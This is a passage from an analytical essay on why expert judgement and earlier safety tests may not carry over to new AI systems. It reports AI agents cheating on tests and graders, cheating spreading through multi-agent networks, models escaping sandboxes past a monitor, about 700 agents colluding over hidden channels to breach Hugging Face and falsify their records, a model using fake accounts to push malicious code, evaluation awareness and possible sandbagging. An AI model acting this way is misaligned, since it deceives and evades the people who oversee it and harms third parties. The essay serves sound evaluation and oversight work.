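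Christiano also thinks that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. That would give researchers more time to develop theory, but it would delay the benefits of AI and might achieve little if other developers carried on. People who reject a slowdown still need to decide what they will do if the theory isn't ready in time. A company could commit to restricting the use of models above a certain level of ability until researchers can show that its tests still work on them. It should make that commitment before it has such a model, because afterwards it will have a strong commercial reason to decide that the existing tests are good enough.

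## Where does expert judgement fail for new kinds of system?

Whether old tests still work on a new model depends on how much it resembles earlier models. Developers often rely on this resemblance. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, lists "Experience with prior models" among its evidence. Philosophers call it projection when people extend a conclusion from observed cases to unobserved ones. Every judgement about how a new model will behave in the world is a projection, and the difficulty is deciding which features of the old models the new one will share.

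### Rival ways to extend the same record

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the invented word "grue" to show that observations alone cannot settle what to predict about new cases. An emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the first emerald examined after that date. Examining more emeralds before then would not show which prediction is right. Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have a long history of making successful predictions with it and none with "grue".

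Some rival descriptions of AI models are much harder to dismiss than the claim that emeralds are grue. A model that has passed every safety test may behave well in general, or only when it recognises a test. Its test record fits both descriptions, and neither has a long history of successful predictions about AI.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies Goodman's riddle to a model that does well on a test of legal questions. The model may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions about a supplied text, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the test results, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model would do if a lawyer asked it for a memo on the current law. More questions of the same kind may not distinguish between them. Evaluators learn more by sampling the real task,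 varying whatever they suspect affects the result, or repeating the study with a different family of models.

Reynolds's main point is about what happens when people join several such steps together. He writes it as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are two inferences and Warr means that there is enough support for the intended use. Good support for each inference separately doesn't guarantee good support for the conclusion that people reach by making one after the other. For example, one study might find that high scorers on a biology test give virologists good advice, and another that people with good advice complete more laboratory work. It would not follow that a high-scoring model helps beginners in the laboratory, because the good advice in the second study may have come from a patient human supervisor.

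Reynolds would have evaluators check that the end of one inference matches the start of the next in five respects: the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. He mentions companies that cited the design of their legal research tools when advertising them as free of hallucinations. A later study found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The check can locate such a gap but not fill it, and someone still has to judge whether two descriptions match closely enough.

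A new model changes the object in every inference at once. How much this matters depends on what is new about it.

### Greater ability of a known kind

The mildest kind of novelty is a model that does the same things better. Experts tend to assume that danger will rise gradually with the scores, and that assumption has mostly held so far. Anthropic had teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology projects, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model remained below its second biological threshold, and Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed. But he wanted to know what number would have crossed the threshold, and he doubted that this method would catch a sudden change in advance.

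Gradual progress can produce a sudden change when a task has many steps. If a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole project about 11% of the time. At 90% per step the figure is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Someone watching the scores on individual steps would see improvement slowing down while the model went from usually failing at the project to usually succeeding.

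Greater ability also tells experts little about what a model will tend to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and found that all five sometimes tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
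| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear link between ability and cheating, and thought the details of a model's training mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, so chance could move its measured cheating rate by about three percentage points either way. The differences between the OpenAI models may therefore be due to chance. The true rates may also be higher, because AISI's automated monitor could have missed some cases.

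Experts will probably notice when a familiar ability improves, as long as their tests are still hard enough to measure the improvement. They are less likely to foresee that a small improvement will make a dangerous project feasible.

### A new architecture or training method

Evaluators who rely on a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, assume that the model cannot do much difficult thinking without writing it down. This limit was a fortunate result of how developers built the models, and a different design could remove it. In *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) recalls that 41 researchers warned of this in July 2025. He also describes a design that OpenAI appears to use in its Astra models, which passes intermediate results through the network several times before producing any readable text.

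AISI has measured how far the assumption still holds by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model AISI had tested reached about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the test does not show whether the new design caused the improvement.

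Another AISI experiment bears more directly on danger. Researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do than of what the public version would do.

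Experts did notice this change, and many had expected it, but they underestimated how fast some of it would happen. AISI interviewed 25 experts about how oversight of AI might change for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which warned that the foundations of that oversight were likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

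They could see the change coming because someone had identified the assumption early and built a way to measure it, but a new training method might break an assumption that nobody has identified. Outsiders are in an even worse position because they often have to infer a model's design from its behaviour or from what the company chooses to disclose.

### Many agents acting together

Most evaluations test one copy of a model at a time. Anyone who uses the results to judge a large group of agents assumes that the group will behave like its members. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this assumption in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents did programming tasks that included a faulty automated test, which they could cheat or report.

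Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reports that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate get away with it. In one experiment, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave only limited protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The habit also carried over to new problems, with 70% of agents cheating if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

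A low rate of cheating in single agents is poor evidence of how a large group will behave. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 256 agents would cheat (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶), and the others might then copy it.

The results vary a lot between models and settings. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, and warnings from honest agents slowed the spread in the networks. Most of the experiments also began with a cheat that the experimenter had planted. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) put an approved cheat into a software project and ran a coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. Zero copies in 200 runs puts the true copying rate in that project below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Neither Vaid's 94% nor Mawer's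 zero can be assumed to hold for agents in general.

Groups of agents can also organise against cheating. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes how Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematical conjectures and a message board. Within an hour, some of them had found a way to fool the grader. The trick spread quickly, but other agents then began checking proofs, warning their peers and boycotting the cheats, without any human telling them to. An expert who had tested the agents separately would have had little basis for predicting either the spread of the cheating or the response to it.

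### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to make the automated grader pass them anyway.

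The investigators concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A test of one agent, scored on that agent's own success, would not have shown this behaviour.

OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Even after the breach was known, the investigators had trouble understanding it. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had been very wrong about at the start: the number of agents involved, how much they communicated, what they wanted, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other, and their efforts to falsify their own records. She had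 assumed, for example, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but most were trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

Cotra works at METR, which had concluded a few months earlier that AI agents could probably start a small rogue deployment. METR's experts had the right general worry but were wrong about the form it would take. The form matters for safeguards because a company that expected agents to steal answers might have guarded the answers and left the grader's records exposed.

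Time and access also limited what the investigators could notice. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and discovered the efforts to falsify records on the second-to-last day. Cotra told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that their view of the incident had changed in big ways over those six days. There was far too much material to read, so they used AI models to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the incident. Wijk said the main problem was that this analysis was credulous and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators saw no specific cases of the model lying to them, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying they were "not confident we would have detected it".

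### Systems that respond to being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. When a model has it, testers can no longer assume that it behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its pre-release tests of models. In one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a figure that 凤凰网科技 also reports.

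A model may wonder whether it is in a test and still do exactly what it would have done anyway, so that figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic used a stricter measure, which looks inside the model for signs that it treats the situation as a test and lets this influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether to be more or less confident in the results, or by how much.

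Two groups of experts have already drawn different conclusions from similar evidence. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations fit the test results but predict different behaviour in real use, which makes this an example of Goodman's riddle. Repeating the tests would not settle the disagreement, but making the models less aware of being tested might, as might good records of what they do after release.

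Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July evaluation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation is simulated. A model that attacks because it wrongly believes its targets are simulated is dangerous whatever its intentions.

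Experts have noticed evaluation awareness partly because models mention it in their written reasoning. In one of AISI's tests, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. This evidence may not last if models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less when they learn that a monitor is watching. A model that hid its abilities would be even harder to catch. Redwood Research considers the existing tests for hidden abilities weak because models probably recognise them and might deliberately do badly.

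### Four regimes of evidence

As a system becomes less like anything people have tested, the evidence about it changes in kind. Barrett and colleagues, whose procedure requires decision-makers to show that they understand a safety argument, found that the argument needs a connection to facts at every level of uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, direct measurements of the system can provide it. At the other extreme, there may be only structural and theoretical arguments. For AI, this range can be divided roughly into four regimes:

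| Regime | Example | Main evidence | What an expert can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct checking | A model in use for one fixed task | Measurements of that model at that task | Better tests and fewer mistakes in reading them |
| Close extension | A successor trained in much the same way | Trends and comparisons with earlier models | Knowledge of which differences have mattered before |
| Distant extension | A new architecture, or a thousand agents working together | Tests of the parts, analogies and partial theory | A list of assumptions that may no longer hold |
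| No precedent | A system far more capable than any person | Structural and theoretical arguments | Arguments that other people can check |

A new system can be similar to earlier ones in some respects and very different in others. Mythos 5.2, for example, might be similar to earlier models in biology but very different from them when hundreds of copies work together. A developer's general statement that the new model resembles the old one leaves out this difference.

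Barrett and colleagues tried their procedure on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which belongs in the last regime. The book argues that developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system ends up with when they train it, that a superintelligent system would therefore probably have goals they did not intend, and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. Current models provide some evidence for the first step, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on AISI's tests although nobody at either company wanted them to. The last step has to rest on theory and analogy because nobody can observe such a conflict.

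The researchers could still apply their procedure to the book, but the trial doesn't show whether the book's argument is sound. They also suggest that if people can't understand a highly advanced AI system, that may itself be useful for a decision-maker to know. Barrett and colleagues point out that very high reliability, as in aviation, takes far more rigour and evidence than everyday reliability. Decisions about superintelligence would need at least that much, yet they have the least evidence available.

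### What expert status adds without a precedent

Nobody has had practice at judging unprecedented systems, so an expert's long experience with current models gives no special reason to trust their intuition about whether a superintelligent model would be safe.

A minister can still reasonably defer to experts on some of the premises. An engineer who trains models knows what the training rewards, and a computer security specialist knows how hard it is to keep an intruder out of a network. But their expertise may not support the conclusion, because Reynolds's principle applies to testimony as well as to test results. The engineer and the security specialist may be thinking of different kinds of system, in which case their well-supported premises do not combine into a well-supported conclusion.

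One objection is that ministers who cannot assess a technical argument themselves will do worse if they ignore credentials. Credentials are probably still useful for deciding whose arguments to read carefully. After that, it seems better to ask experts who disagree to identify the first premise they disagree about, and then to look for evidence about that premise. A real gap in the argument should count equally whether an outsider or a famous researcher finds it.

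### Overlapping scales and small steps

Thermometry offers one way to extend evidence beyond an instrument's range. One can connect the scale of Josiah Wedgwood's clay cylinders to that of an ordinary thermometer by comparing them at temperatures where both work, without a general theory of heat. AI evaluators can do something similar when models start to get nearly everything right on an old test. They can give the old test and a harder one to several models that score neither very low nor very high on either, and use the results to connect the scores.

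The connection between two scales becomes less reliable further from the range where they overlap. If the scales are lined up at two points 100 degrees apart, and each comparison could be off by 5 degrees, the size of a degree could be wrong by as much as 10%, which would produce an error of about 200 degrees at a point 2,000 degrees further on. The method also requires both instruments to measure the same thing throughout. If models recognise the harder test but not the old one, lining up the scores will hide the change in what is being measured. For systems without precedent, there may be no overlap.

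Developers can make projection easier by taking small steps, so that each model closely resembles one that people have already used. But if each new model had a 3% chance of differing from the last in an important way that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such change over ten models would be 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Evaluators can reduce this problem by also comparing each new model with much older ones and by rechecking the original assumptions every few releases.

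A small change in a model can also cause a large change in how a group of agents behaves. If each cheating agent leads 0.9 others to cheat on average, a single cheating agent results in about ten in total, because 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the spread dies out. If a slightly more persuasive model raises the average to 1.1, the cheating can keep spreading until there are no more agents to reach. Only tests of whole groups are likely to show how close a model is to the threshold of 1.

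### Wider margins and restricted systems

A company can allow for poor projections by acting well before it expects a model to become dangerous, but unlike an aircraft engineer, it has no theory for deciding how large that safety margin should be. In AISI's test of unwritten reasoning, the best result rose from about 6 minutes to about 40, so even a margin that allowed for a fivefold increase would have been too small. Such surprises can help set the next margin. But no margin on a single agent's score would have protected against the Hugging Face attack, because the score did not measure the source of the danger.

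It may be better to change the system so that existing evidence applies to it. Barrett and colleagues found that when people struggle to understand one part of a safety decision, they can sometimes solve the problem by changing another part. If nobody knows how a thousand agents will behave together, a company can run ten instead. If the evidence covers only models that write out their reasoning, it can avoid designs that hide more of that reasoning. This moves a system from the third regime towards the second, but the system loses some of the ability or speed that made it attractive.

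The company then has to show that the restriction works. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so an assessment that assumed they were would have been wrong. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that denying agents any legitimate way to communicate encourages them to find a hidden one, and recommend giving them channels that people can monitor. That seems sensible for agents that need to cooperate, but they could still use a hidden channel as well.

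Monitoring a system after release can provide evidence that pre-release tests lack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. AISI still finds monitors useful, particularly when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, and its monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. But systems are becoming harder to monitor, and AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself.

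A good record under restrictions is evidence about the restricted system. If a company closely monitors ten agents that behave well for six months, then removes the monitor or adds another 990 agents, it has created a new system and needs separate evidence for it.
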